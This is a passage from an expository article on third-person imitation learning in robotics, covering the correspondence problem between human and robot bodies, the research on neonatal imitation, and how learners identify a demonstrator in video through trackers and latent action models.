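# Third-person imitation learning and the correspondence problem between human and robot bodies

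## Learning by watching someone else

In imitation learning, a robot or program (the learner) acquires a skill from examples of someone performing it, without anyone programming it by hand. In third-person imitation learning, the examples are recordings of another agent (the demonstrator), usually a person, who has a different body from the learner and is filmed from outside. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, distinguished this problem from the more usual first-person kind, in which the learner receives examples in terms of its own observations and actions. They pointed out that people routinely learn in the third person by watching others achieve something, inferring what the task was, and then doing it themselves.

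Interest in the problem has grown because robot data take a lot of time and equipment to collect. Collecting roughly 130,000 demonstration episodes for RT-1, a robot control model from Google, took 13 robots and 17 months, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026). The large pooled datasets mentioned in the same paper hold only about a million robot trajectories each. Video of people is more plentiful. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists one model, GR-2, that used 38 million clips of it in training.

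A robot in a kitchen watches through its camera as a person picks up a cup from the counter and puts it on a drying rack, while someone else walks past in the background. Later, the robot stands at the same counter with a different cup in front of it and has to put that cup on the rack itself.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) builds it from a few parts. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, including the angles of the robot's joints, whether the gripper is open, and where the cup and the rack are. An action *a* is something the agent can command in that state, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state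 *s′*. This probability depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. A reward function R(s, a) represents the goal by assigning a number to each pair of state and action. For the cup, it might assign 1 whenever the cup is standing on the rack and 0 otherwise.

A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect,

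R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …,

averaged over the chances involved, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

The person and the robot each have a process of this kind. They share the counter and the cup, but their bodies and available actions differ. An agent's embodiment is its body, including its joints, sensors, limits and possible actions. Its domain consists of its states, actions and transition rule, but not the reward. In practice, a robot must act on observations, meaning camera images and readings from its own joints, because it does not have direct access to the state.

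In reinforcement learning, a robot searches by trial and error for a policy that scores well on a reward function. But somebody has to write the reward function, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that an optimiser may exploit a badly written one in unwanted ways. Trial and error with a real robot arm is also slow and sometimes dangerous. It is often easier to show the robot what to do.

### Copying the action, or inferring the goal

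The simplest way to use a demonstration is behavioural cloning. Someone records pairs of observations and the actions an expert took in response, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy until it gives those actions high probability. This requires no reward function. Many current vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions, learn in essentially this way. According to Feng and colleagues, each step of their training data contains an image, the state of the robot's body and the action taken, along with the instruction, and the model learns to predict a short run of future actions from what came before.

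A well-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that small errors compound. If the cloned policy brings the gripper in a centimetre too far to the left, the robot sees the cup from a position that no demonstration contained, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and to take it even further from what it has seen. One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the robot acts, an expert gives the right action for each state the robot reached, and the policy is retrained on those answers. This requires an expert who can answer in the robot's own actions, which a recording of a person at a counter cannot provide.

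Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the expert's goal rather than copy the expert's actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner can then work out its own policy for that reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car crossing a city. A behavioural clone learns to turn right at a certain junction but has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. IRL might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference that also applies to streets the expert never drove.

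Behaviour does not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration, and many less trivial rewards fit equally well. IRL algorithms therefore either add a criterion for choosing among rewards or ensure that the choice has little effect on the result. Apprenticeship learning does the latter. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ lists measurable properties of the situation and the weights w are unknown. The value of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less. The learner therefore does about as well as the expert under the true reward without identifying that reward.

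For a learner with a different body, IRL seems the better choice. Gammelli and colleagues note that the expert's best policy may not be best for a robot with different joints and capabilities. A hand and a gripper can still share a goal, such as "the cup should be on the rack". But the feature-matching argument holds only if the features mean the same thing for the person and the robot, so that φ can be computed from the behaviour of each and the results compared. More generally, Stadie and colleagues point out that applying either behavioural cloning or IRL directly to a third-person demonstration requires a map from the demonstrator's observations and actions to the learner's, which is often hard to obtain.

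### What a video of a person leaves out

A first-person demonstration doesn't need to be mapped from another body to the robot's, because the data already come from the robot itself. An operator may drive the robot arm with a hand-held controller, or take hold of the arm and guide it to the cup and then to the rack. Either way, the recording contains the robot's own camera images, joint positions and movements.

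A video of the person at the counter contains much less. It shows fingers closing round a cup but contains no motor commands. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) represents ordinary robot imitation data as pairs of an observation and an action, while human video usually provides only the observations, sometimes with a caption. The video also doesn't record force. A person grips a paper cup and a ceramic one quite differently, but the two grips can look the same on film. It has no equivalent of the robot's joint sensors, which measure the body from inside. The camera is not where the robot's camera will be, and the person's hand has five fingers, where the robot's may have two. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, by Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), uses almost the same example, in which the goal can remain "lift the cup" while a change in the number of fingers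 changes both the grasp and the pattern of contact that will succeed.

Much recent work uses egocentric video, filmed by a camera on the person's own head. This is first-person footage in the ordinary sense, but for the robot it is still a third-person demonstration. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the limitations of such footage: it contains no robot action commands, it doesn't provide enough information to determine the forces and contact dynamics, its viewpoint differs from that of the robot's camera, and human hands differ from grippers in shape and movement. Footage from a camera across the room has nearly the same limitations, though a head camera gives a close view of the hands and the object. Instruments can fill some of the gaps. A sensor glove, for example, can record finger motion or force, but people have to wear it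 during filming, and the millions of existing clips were filmed without one.

The video still shows which objects matter, the order of the steps, and the final state of the scene. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, distinguishes uses of human video by how closely the footage has to correspond to the target robot. Training a vision system to recognise cups and racks requires the least correspondence, extracting subgoals such as "cup off the counter" requires more, and recovering the actions themselves requires the most.

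Stadie and colleagues also state the third-person problem formally, using two Markov decision processes, one for the expert and one for the learner. The learner receives traces of the states the expert passed through while acting optimally under an unknown reward, and must find a policy that is optimal under the reward in its own process. The definition does not specify how the two rewards are related. This causes no trouble in their experiments, because expert and learner pursue the same goal in two versions of one simulated environment that differ in things like camera angle and colour, but in a kitchen nobody has matched the person's and the robot's goals in advance.

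### Three questions about the cup

The problem of identification is to work out which part of the observed world is the demonstrator and which changes are that demonstrator's actions. In the video, a passer-by crossing the whole frame may well change more of the image than the demonstrator's hand with the cup, and a method that looks only for the largest movement will then attend to the wrong person. Shadows also shift, and the cup moves without being an agent. A change in the video that the demonstrator's actions did not cause, such as the passer-by's walk, is a distractor.

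For a robot to imitate a person, something in the robot has to correspond to the person's body and actions. A person may pick up a mug by hooking a finger through the handle, while a two-fingered gripper might do better to pinch the rim. Whether these count as the same action depends on a correspondence, roughly a pairing of the two agents' states and actions under which matching actions lead from matching states to matching states. The footage doesn't specify this pairing, and a given robot may have no counterpart for some human movements.

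A video of a person putting a cup upside down on a rack fits several goals. The person may have wanted the cup on the rack, or upside down so it would drain, or they may only have wanted to clear the counter and the rack was nearest. These goals lead to different actions only when circumstances change. If the rack is full, for example, a robot that learned "clear the counter" will put the cup in a cupboard, while one that learned "cup on rack" will look for a gap between the plates.

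A robot learning by watching has to work out whom to watch, what that person is trying to do, and how closely to copy their movements, and these answers depend on each other. The robot can hardly infer a goal before it knows whose behaviour to explain, but if a cup ends up on the rack, that is a clue that the person holding it was the one to watch. How closely the gripper must match the hand depends on what the movement was for.

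Robots can already imitate people on some tasks, but their success varies widely. In *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) filmed six people doing ten tabletop tasks and tested how well several methods could reproduce the tasks with a simulated robot arm. Two versions of the VLA π0.5 that took frames of the human video as input performed best overall. In uncluttered scenes, they closed a drawer in 98% and 100% of trials, put a bowl on a plate in 32% and 47%, and stacked three cups in 12% and 8%. SeeDo, which first turns the video into written instructions, put the bowl on the plate in 71% of trials but never stacked the cups, which suggests that a usable description of a task does not by itself give a robot the precision to carry it out. The benchmark also supplies robot trajectories for training, so success does not mean that a robot learned its actions from video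 alone. Adding unrelated objects to the table had mixed effects on the two π0.5 versions. Their success with the bowl rose to 87% and 88%, while their success at pressing a toaster button fell from 83% and 88% to 45% and 57%. Unrelated objects are also easier to handle than a second person walking through the frame.

### When nobody has pointed out the human

IRL as usually formulated assumes that the demonstrator has already been identified. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the input is a set of expert trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, so somebody has already decided who the expert is and what counts as an action. Assistance games, two-player models in which a robot serves a human's reward function that only the human knows, rely on the same assumption. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues,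 2016) includes the human's set of possible actions in the definition of the game and lets the robot observe which one the human takes. Later versions, including *AssistanceZero* (2025) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), also start with a human player who has a given set of actions. This simplification is reasonable when the research question is how to infer the goal, but solving the game does not show how a robot could identify the demonstrator or their actions.

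In robotics laboratories, people make imitation easier by aiming the camera at the demonstrator, starting the recording when the task starts, and often running software that somebody else trained to find human hands. The problem is harder without this help. Suppose an AI has learned a world model, a model that predicts the AI's observations from internal states, purely by getting better at prediction. A person at a kitchen counter has some effect on those internal states, since a model that left people out would predict kitchens badly. But no part of the model is labeled "human". The person might be represented by one variable or by a pattern across thousands of variables, mixed in with the cup and the light from the window. To act on that person's goals, the AI would have to find the person in the model, distinguish the person's actions from everything else that changes, and work out what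 the actions were for.

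## What it means for two different bodies to correspond

Even if the robot at the kitchen counter knows whom to watch and can follow that person's arm, it still has to work out which of its own movements would amount to doing the same thing. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, call this the correspondence problem, as do psychologists who study infants. In their informal version, a learner watches a demonstrator go from a starting state through a series of subgoals, then has to find actions its own body can perform that lead from a corresponding starting state through corresponding subgoals. A subgoal can be a state to reach, an action to perform or an effect on the surroundings.

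### The matching condition

The formal version starts with two sets of states, X for the demonstrator and Y for the learner. A state here includes the surroundings as well as the body. Write xs for the state that results when the demonstrator performs the action sequence s in state x, and yt for the state that results when the learner performs t in state y. A correspondence then consists of a set Φ of pairs of states and a set Ψ of pairs of action sequences that together satisfy one condition:

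if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ.

For example, a hand closed around a cup might match a gripper closed on the cup's rim, and the person's lift might match the robot's lift. If so, the cup raised in the hand must match the cup raised in the gripper. Ψ pairs sequences of actions because the robot may need several commands to reproduce one smooth movement by the person.

The condition is easy to satisfy in useless ways. If Φ pairs every state of the person with every state of the robot, then any two actions match, because whatever states they lead to are already paired. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn therefore add a measure of how good a match is. Someone divides the demonstration into k action sequences s₁, …, sₖ, which take the demonstrator from x₀ through the states x₁, …, xₖ. The learner starts in a state y₀ that corresponds to x₀. It looks for a correspondence, and for sequences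 t₁, …, tₖ of its own leading through y₁, …, yₖ, that make the total

d((x₁, s₁), (y₁, t₁)) + … + d((xₖ, sₖ), (yₖ, tₖ))

as small as possible. The error measure d gives a number for how far apart the two agents are at each step, and k is the granularity, or fineness, of the match. With k = 1, only the end result matters, so any way of getting the cup onto the rack will do. With k = 4, the robot might have to reach, grasp, lift and place in that order.

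Different choices of d and k produce what psychologists treat as different kinds of social learning. If d depends only on the actions, the learner is mimicking. If d depends only on the states, the learner is emulating, which means reproducing results without regard to how the demonstrator got them. If d depends on both and k is large, the learner is close to imitating in the strict sense.

Φ and Ψ don't have to cover everything or pair items one to one. A robot can copy a person's arm-waving with a correspondence that leaves out the legs, whether or not the robot has legs. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn give an example from Louis Herman's experiments with dolphins. The dolphins wiggled their pectoral fins when a person waved bent forearms, and raised their tails when a person raised their legs out of the water. Because two legs correspond to one tail, some differences between human movements presumably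 have no counterpart in the dolphin's. The mapping was still useful because the dolphins could apply it to many different movements.

### Who decides what counts as a match

Even two people with nearly identical bodies can correspond in more than one way. If a person facing you raises their left arm, you could copy them by raising your left arm, or your right as a mirror image. If they pick up a brush, you could pick up the same brush or another of the same kind. If they unwrap a chocolate without tearing the paper, keeping the paper intact may or may not be part of what they intend.

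Nehaniv and Dautenhahn conclude that a match depends on an observer's criterion. The observer may be the learner, the demonstrator or a third party, and their judgements can differ. They imagine a bird that learns to copy a dog whistle. A person can't hear the sound, and so can judge the copy only with a device that lowers the pitch. The dolphin experiments raise a similar doubt, since the experimenters may have supplied the correspondence between legs and tail, regardless of what the dolphins understood.

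Some imitations are still better than others, because once someone has fixed d and k, how well a learner does is a matter of fact. But the definition does not supply d, k or the goals. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn use "goal" broadly enough to cover a bacterium following a chemical gradient towards food, and they allow an observer to attribute a subgoal from outside. Like IRL and assistance games, the definition assumes that someone has already identified the demonstrator, because it starts from a list of each agent's possible states and actions.

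### Two arms of different lengths

Seen from above, a person's arm can be modeled as two straight links, 0.30 m from shoulder to elbow and 0.25 m from elbow to hand. The shoulder is at the origin, and the arm starts stretched out along the x-axis. The person bends the elbow by 90°, which brings the hand to (0.30, 0.25). The robot's arm also starts straight, but its two links are each 0.20 m long.

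If the robot copies the action, it also bends its elbow by 90°. Its hand ends up at (0.20, 0.20), which is √(0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11 m from where the person's hand went, far enough to miss a cup.

If the robot copies the effect instead, its hand has to reach (0.30, 0.25), which is r = √(0.30² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.39 m from the shoulder. For two links of equal length l and an elbow bend θ, r² = 2l²(1 + cos θ). This gives cos θ = 0.1525/0.08 − 1 ≈ 0.906, so the elbow bends by only about 25° and the shoulder turns by about 27°. The arm is almost straight and looks little like the person's. A second solution bends the elbow 25° the other way with the shoulder at 52°, so two robot poses match the same human pose.

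A third option is to copy the state, meaning the whole posture. One way to measure how closely the postures match is to average the distance between the two bodies' elbows and the distance between their hands. The pose that minimizes this average lies between the poses from the other two options.

| What the robot matches | Shoulder turn | Elbow bend | Hand ends at (m) | Distance from the person's hand | Average distance, elbow and hand |
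|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (joint turns) | 0° | 90° | (0.20, 0.20) | 11.2 cm | 10.6 cm |
| State (posture) | 16.5° | 44° | (0.29, 0.23) | 2.1 cm | 7.2 cm |
| Effect (hand position) | 27° | 25° | (0.30, 0.25) | 0 cm | 7.6 cm |

Each row is best by its own measure. The joint angles probably matter most for waving or dancing, but to pick up a cup, the hand has to be where the cup is. Retargeting whole-body human motion to a humanoid robot involves the same trade-off over many more joints.

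If Φ pairs arms with the same joint angles and Ψ pairs equal joint turns, the matching condition holds from any starting pose, as long as the robot's joints can turn far enough. If Φ instead pairs arms whose hands are in the same place, no single joint turn by the robot can match a 90° turn of the person's elbow in every case, because the elbow turn moves the hand differently depending on how the arm was bent beforehand. This second pairing works only if the actions are described as movements of the hand through space, such as "25 cm to the left". It is also partial, because the person can reach 0.55 m and the robot only 0.40 m.

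### What changing the metric did to ALICE

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn also worked on a program that learns a correspondence by trying things out. In *Imitation With ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002) ran it on a chessboard, where pieces with different movement rules stand in for agents with different bodies. A queen moves at random, and another piece tries to reproduce its walk.

Without ALICE, the learner uses the squares where the queen stopped as targets. It makes whichever legal move brings it closest to the next target, and gives up on that target when no single move would bring it closer. ALICE adds a correspondence library, which stores sequences of the learner's own moves for each queen move seen so far. The program also searches the learner's past moves, two to four at a time, for sequences that happened to produce the same displacement as a known queen move, and adds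 them to the library.

The knight gained most from this. A knight one square west of its target is stuck under the simple method, because no single jump brings it closer. It can get there in three jumps: one square east and two north, then two east and one south, then two west and one south. Without ALICE, the knight reached fewer than 20% of the target squares on average. With ALICE, it eventually reached nearly all of them, and the difference was statistically significant after about 75 attempts. The remaining failures occurred near the edges of the board, where there was not always room to complete a stored sequence, and they disappeared on a board of 100 by 100 squares.

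ALICE made no significant difference for the bishop, which can reach only half the squares on a board regardless of what it learns. The king and rook imitated the queen perfectly without ALICE, but this result also depends on the chosen criterion. Alissandrakis and colleagues did not score speed, and the king may need three moves to cover what the queen covers in one.

They also varied how the learner measures the remaining distance to a target x squares across and y squares up. The three metrics were |x| + |y|, the straight-line distance √(x² + y²), and the larger of |x| and |y|. Suppose a rook's target is three squares east and three north. By the first metric, the rook starts 6 away. Moving three squares east reduces this to 3, and then moving three north reduces it to 0. By the last metric, it starts 3 away and would still be 3 away after moving east, so it never moves. Overall, the choice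 of metric had no significant effect on the scores, but it changed the routes the pieces took. Granularity also changed the routes. A bishop that matched only the end of the queen's walk could take a very different path from one that matched each stop along the way.

The choice of metric mattered more when the learner was an arm. In *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn simulated arms that moved in a flat plane and drew lines with their tips. At every step, a joint could turn 10° either way or stay still. The action metric compared joint turns, the state metric compared the positions of corresponding joints, and the effect metric compared the strokes the tips drew.

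In one experiment, the learner began with the same three links as the demonstrator, each 20 units long, and the middle link shrank by one unit after every attempt. After ten attempts, the learner using the action metric drew a smaller version of the demonstrator's pattern. The learner using the state metric tended to preserve the pattern's shape by seeking similar poses. The effect metric gave very poor results when the learner's arm was shorter than the demonstrator's, because a short arm turning 10° at a time can't draw strokes as long as a long arm can. The action metric worked better because a short arm can still turn through the same angles.

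In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, imitation under the action metric broke down when the links became too short, then recovered as they grew back. In another test, a three-link arm demonstrated a pattern to a two-link arm, which then demonstrated its own version to a second three-link arm. The last arm reproduced the original pattern exactly, although the middle arm had drawn something visibly different. The middle arm's drawing preserved enough for the next learner, even though on its own it might have looked like a failed imitation.

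These were small simulations. The chess pieces received the queen's moves already divided up and free of noise, and the arms could pass through themselves. The researchers chose the metric in every simulation. ALICE learned which of its own actions best satisfied that metric, but it could not learn which metric the demonstrator would have wanted.

### Matching the effect, but which effect?

In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues found that matching effects while leaving the robot's movements free, which seems natural for household tasks, leaves a good deal undecided. A person moved three coloured blocks around a table while sensors recorded the blocks' positions. A system called JABBERWOCKY then produced commands for two simulated learners. One was an overhead arm that could pick up blocks, and the other was a set of three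 small wheeled robots that stood in for the blocks.

Suppose the person slides a cup 40 cm to the right, onto the rack. The robot could slide its own cup 40 cm to the right, put it at the same point in the room, or put it in the same position relative to the other objects. All three give the same result if everything starts where it did in the demonstration. If the robot's cup starts 20 cm from the rack, copying the 40 cm movement carries it past the rack. If someone has moved the rack, copying the point in the room leaves the cup on the counter. Similarly, when the person rotates an object, the robot could turn its own object by the same amount or leave it facing the same way as the person's.

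The two-link arm has this ambiguity as well, because copying the hand's shift and copying its final position both count as matching the effect. The person's hand moved from (0.55, 0) to (0.30, 0.25), a shift of 0.25 m back and 0.25 m up. The robot's hand starts at (0.40, 0), so the same shift takes it to (0.15, 0.25), which requires an elbow bend of about 86°. Copying the final position required 25°.

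Alissandrakis and colleagues planned a module that would work out from the demonstration which metric to use, but in the version they tested, they supplied the metrics themselves. They note that there may not always be one correct metric, and that a learner may have to switch metrics partway through a task. For the cup, the sensible metric is its position relative to the rack, but a robot can only select that metric if it has some information about what the person wanted.

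### How infants come by the correspondence

People imitate one another without being given a metric, and it is not obvious how they start. An infant watching an adult stick out their tongue sees the adult's face but can only feel its own tongue. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's definition covers this case if Φ and Ψ relate how a movement looks, sounds or feels to the infant's own states and actions. Psychologists disagree about whether infants are born with these links.

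In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that very young infants copied adults' gestures. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, in which infants 12 to 17 days old watched a passive face for 90 seconds. The adult then stuck out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips, making the gesture four times in 15 seconds, and the infant had 20 seconds to respond. Six students watched the videos without knowing which gesture the infant had seen, and ranked the gestures by how likely the infant was to be imitating each one. Meltzoff proposes that infants are born with a way of representing actions that applies both to their own and to other people's. Vincini, Jhang and colleagues (2017), in *Neonatal Imitation*, compare this account, known as active intermodal matching, with others based on association or general arousal.

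The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn to imitate. In her theory of associative sequence learning, developed with Elizabeth Ray, experience links the sight or sound of a movement to the motor pattern that produces it. Infants get this experience when they watch their own hands move and when adults copy their expressions, as adults often do. Once the links exist, an infant can imitate a longer action by learning the order of its parts. If the theory is right, newborns should not match particular gestures, because they have had little chance to form the links.

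Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested newborn imitation by showing 106 infants eleven displays at about 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. Nine were gestures: four with the face, two with the hand and three with the voice. In the other two, a spoon poked out of a tube like a tongue and a box opened like a mouth. For each gesture, the researchers compared how often infants made it after seeing it with how often they made it after each of the other ten displays.

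None of the nine gestures passed this test, though tongue protrusion came closest. Infants stuck out their tongues more after seeing an adult do so than after seven of the other displays, but no more than after a mouth opening, a happy face or a sad face. They made happy faces more often in response to an adult saying "mmm" than to a happy face. Oostenbroek and colleagues could also reproduce the earlier positive findings by using fewer comparisons. Infants appeared to imitate tongue protrusion at 1 and 9 weeks when mouth opening was the only control, but the effect was absent at every age when the happy face was the only control. Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, took the study as evidence that the capacity to imitate is not inborn.

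Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed eleven flaws in that study's design, some of them serious. Newborns can't produce an "ee" vowel, so they can hardly imitate one. Infants saw each gesture for at most 30 seconds, but earlier studies found imitation far more reliably with 60 seconds or more. Some infants were drowsy, and eleven displays in a row is a lot for a week-old baby.

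Meltzoff and colleagues also reanalysed the data. They compared tongue protrusions after the tongue display with the average across all ten other displays, and found a significant difference at every age. The effects were fairly small, between 0.24 and 0.40 standard deviations. They also objected to requiring a significant result against every control separately. Even if the effect is real and each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it, about two in ten should fail. If the ten comparisons were independent, which they are not, all of them would succeed only about 11% of the time.

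That objection is fair, but averaging the controls changes the question. The average includes a box and a tube, and infants stuck out their tongues about as often after three other facial gestures as after the tongue display. The reanalysis is good evidence that infants stick out their tongues more after a tongue display than after the average display, but weaker evidence that they match the particular gesture they see. A general response to moving faces doesn't fully explain the data either, since the adults' faces also moved when they made the vocal sounds, and infants stuck out their tongues less often after those displays. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour*, a 2020 follow-up, describes the reanalysis as post hoc and statistically liberal.

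*Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* offers another reply, pointing out that most studies with null results tested infants after the first week of life, while the vast majority of studies within the first week found imitation. Oostenbroek and colleagues' youngest group averaged 11 days, so their data can't rule out an ability that fades very early. But the infants in the 1977 experiment described above were at least 12 days old, so age alone can't explain why the results conflict.

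Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, pooled 336 results from 33 samples of newborns. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations, but results varied widely between studies. The institution where the researchers worked accounted for the variation, while thirteen features of method that earlier reviewers had blamed for failures to find imitation did not. Davis and colleagues suggest that some laboratories may do something important that nobody has recorded, or that the effect may come from flexibility in how researchers collect and analyse their data. Several of them also worked on the 2016 study, so they have a stake in the answer, as Meltzoff has long had in the opposite one.

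The evidence for an inborn, general solution to the correspondence problem is therefore weak. The most consistent finding concerns one gesture, and a single gesture could have a much simpler cause than a system that maps other people's bodies onto one's own. But a failure to imitate at nine weeks doesn't establish Heyes's account either, because an ability can mature after birth without being learned. To tell learning from maturation, researchers would have to change what infants experience and see whether their imitation changes with it.

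## How the learner finds the demonstrator in a video

A robot watching a video has only pixels, so it must identify which ones belong to the demonstrator before it can look for a correspondence. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn treat whom to imitate as a separate question from when, what and how to imitate. Working systems find the demonstrator using the camera's position, software trained on images labelled by people, or movement in the video.

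### The person wearing the camera

If the camera is on somebody's head, the demonstrator is by convention the wearer. *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used this convention to train robot arms on four tasks, with 30 minutes of video for each. A person wearing camera glasses served bread, unstacked cups, watered flowers and turned the crank of an adjustable table. The glasses come with software that tracks the wearer's head and estimates the 3D positions of their hands, so nobody had to point out the demonstrator. The robot succeeded in 92.5% of trials on average without any robot data in its training. An established imitation method succeeded in 51.2% after training on 30 minutes of someone operating the robot by remote control.

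The system still needed a person to type a short description of each object that mattered in the rest of the scene. A detector then used the description to find the object in the image.

Even when the demonstrator wears the camera, the software still has to work out which changes in the image are the wearer's actions. If a second person reaches in to take a cup, the software has to tell that person's hand from the wearer's. It also has to account for the wearer's head movements. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EgoLAM* that when the wearer turns left, a cup shifts to the right in the image even if nobody has touched it. A program that compares two frames could easily mistake this shift for a push.

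### Trackers that learn from labelled people

Third-person video can include passers-by as well as the demonstrator. Systems that use such footage usually start with a person detector, a neural network trained on photographs in which annotators drew a box or an outline around each person. To train a body tracker, annotators also mark joints. COCO, a widely used public image collection, has up to 17 points per person, from the nose to the ankles. Hand datasets often have 21 points per hand, one at the wrist and four along each finger. Annotators can't mark depth on a flat photograph, so labels for three-dimensional poses usually come from motion-capture equipment or rooms with many cameras.

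During training, the learning algorithm adjusts the network until the boxes and joint positions it predicts are close to those the annotators marked. The network therefore learns the category "person" from the annotators' labels, and doesn't have to learn without labels that people are the things in a kitchen that act.

A simple tracker follows someone through a video by running the detector on every frame and linking boxes that overlap or look alike. With SAM 2, a segmentation model from Meta, a user instead clicks on an object in one frame or draws a box around it. The model outlines the object, stores features of it in memory, and compares each new frame with that memory to find the object again. *HumanEgo* uses SAM 2 to outline the wearer's hand and arm, but the model follows whatever the user selects, which could also be a cup or a shadow.

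*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the ways SAM 2 can fail. The prompt may be ambiguous, the body may be unlike anything in the training data, or the outline may drift from one object to another. If the passer-by crosses in front of the demonstrator, a drifting outline could leave the robot studying the wrong person for the rest of the video.

Even a perfect detector would return two people in the cup video without identifying the demonstrator, and an imperfect one may also return a reflection or a mannequin. Simple selection rules include choosing the largest box, the most confident detection or the person nearest the centre of the frame, but all of these can pick the passer-by, who may be closer to the camera. It would be better to look for the person whose hands touch the object, although someone else may be wiping the same counter. The most reliable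 solution is to have someone click on the demonstrator in the first frame, or to film only one person.

Tracking errors can also spoil the training data when it is clear who the demonstrator is. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), Xiang, Liu and colleagues trained a robot policy on human video from head-worn cameras, using hand movements estimated by software as the action labels. The robot's success rate rose as they went from 1,000 to 3,000 hours of video, but at 5,000 hours it fell to 55.0%, the same as with no human video. They suggest that the software produced plausible but wrong hand positions when the camera moved or something hid the hand, and that these errors built up as the team added more sources. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the 55.0% figure comes from only 60 trials.

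### Inferring an action from what changed

Latent action models are designed to work without labels for people or hands. A latent action is a code, inferred from unlabelled video, for whatever changed between two frames. LAPO, a model that many later ones build on, learns these codes with two neural networks.

Two frames of the cup video, *o* and *o′*, are a fraction of a second apart. The person's hand is 10 cm from the rack in the first frame and 8 cm away in the second. The inverse model takes both frames and produces a code *z*, which may be a list of 128 numbers. The forward model takes only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame as *ô′*. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the prediction error, ‖*ô′* − *o′*‖².

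Designers use a bottleneck to limit how much information the code can carry, because otherwise the inverse model could put the whole second frame into the code and the forward model could copy it out. They may make the code short, add noise to it, or allow only codes from a fixed list (quantisation). The forward model already has the counter, the cup and the rack from the first frame, so the code only needs to supply what changed. If only the arm moves, the most compact description of the change is a description of the arm's movement.

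To use the codes, researchers run the inverse model over all their video to label each pair of frames with a code. They then train a policy to predict the code from the current frame alone, since a robot choosing its next action doesn't have the next frame yet. Finally, they use a few recordings with known commands to train a small decoder that turns codes into robot commands.

This can go wrong when a passer-by walks through the frame. Suppose that between the two frames the demonstrator's arm changes 2,000 pixels and the passer-by changes 10,000, by about the same amount per pixel, and that the code has room to describe only one of the movements. The forward model gets 10,000 pixels wrong if the code describes the arm, but only 2,000 if it describes the passer-by. Training reduces the total error, so the code will tend to describe the passer-by. A policy that learns from these codes will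 predict how the passer-by is about to walk instead of the arm movements needed to pick up a cup.

This assumes that the forward model can't predict the passer-by's movement without the code. If the person walks at a steady pace and the model receives several past frames, it may predict the next step from those frames, so more of the code can describe the arm. Somebody who keeps stopping to look at a phone would be harder to predict.

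Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved a version of this for linear models. They write the next frame as *o′* = *o* + *q* + *ε*, where *q* is the change due to the action and *ε* is the change due to everything else. If *ε* varies in every direction of the observation space, every code that minimises the prediction error depends on the new background. This is because the forward model receives only the old frame and the code, so any new information about the background must come from the code.

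They also tested a nonlinear model on videos of robots. Each video had a second version in which software had replaced the robot with a different one making the same movement. They computed a code from the first robot's current frame and the second robot's next frame, then gave the forward model this code and the first robot's current frame. The predicted frame looked more like the second robot than the first, which showed that the code contained part of the next frame, including the robot's appearance, and not only the movement.

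### What distractors do to latent actions

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured the effect of distractors on four simulated control tasks: a running cheetah, a running two-legged walker, a hopping one-legged body and a walking humanoid. They collected 5,000 trajectories for each task. In the distracting version, videos played in the background, the camera shook and the body changed colour. They chose the hardest setting at which behavioural cloning could still match the expert given all the true actions, so a poor result would reflect the quality of the latent action codes.

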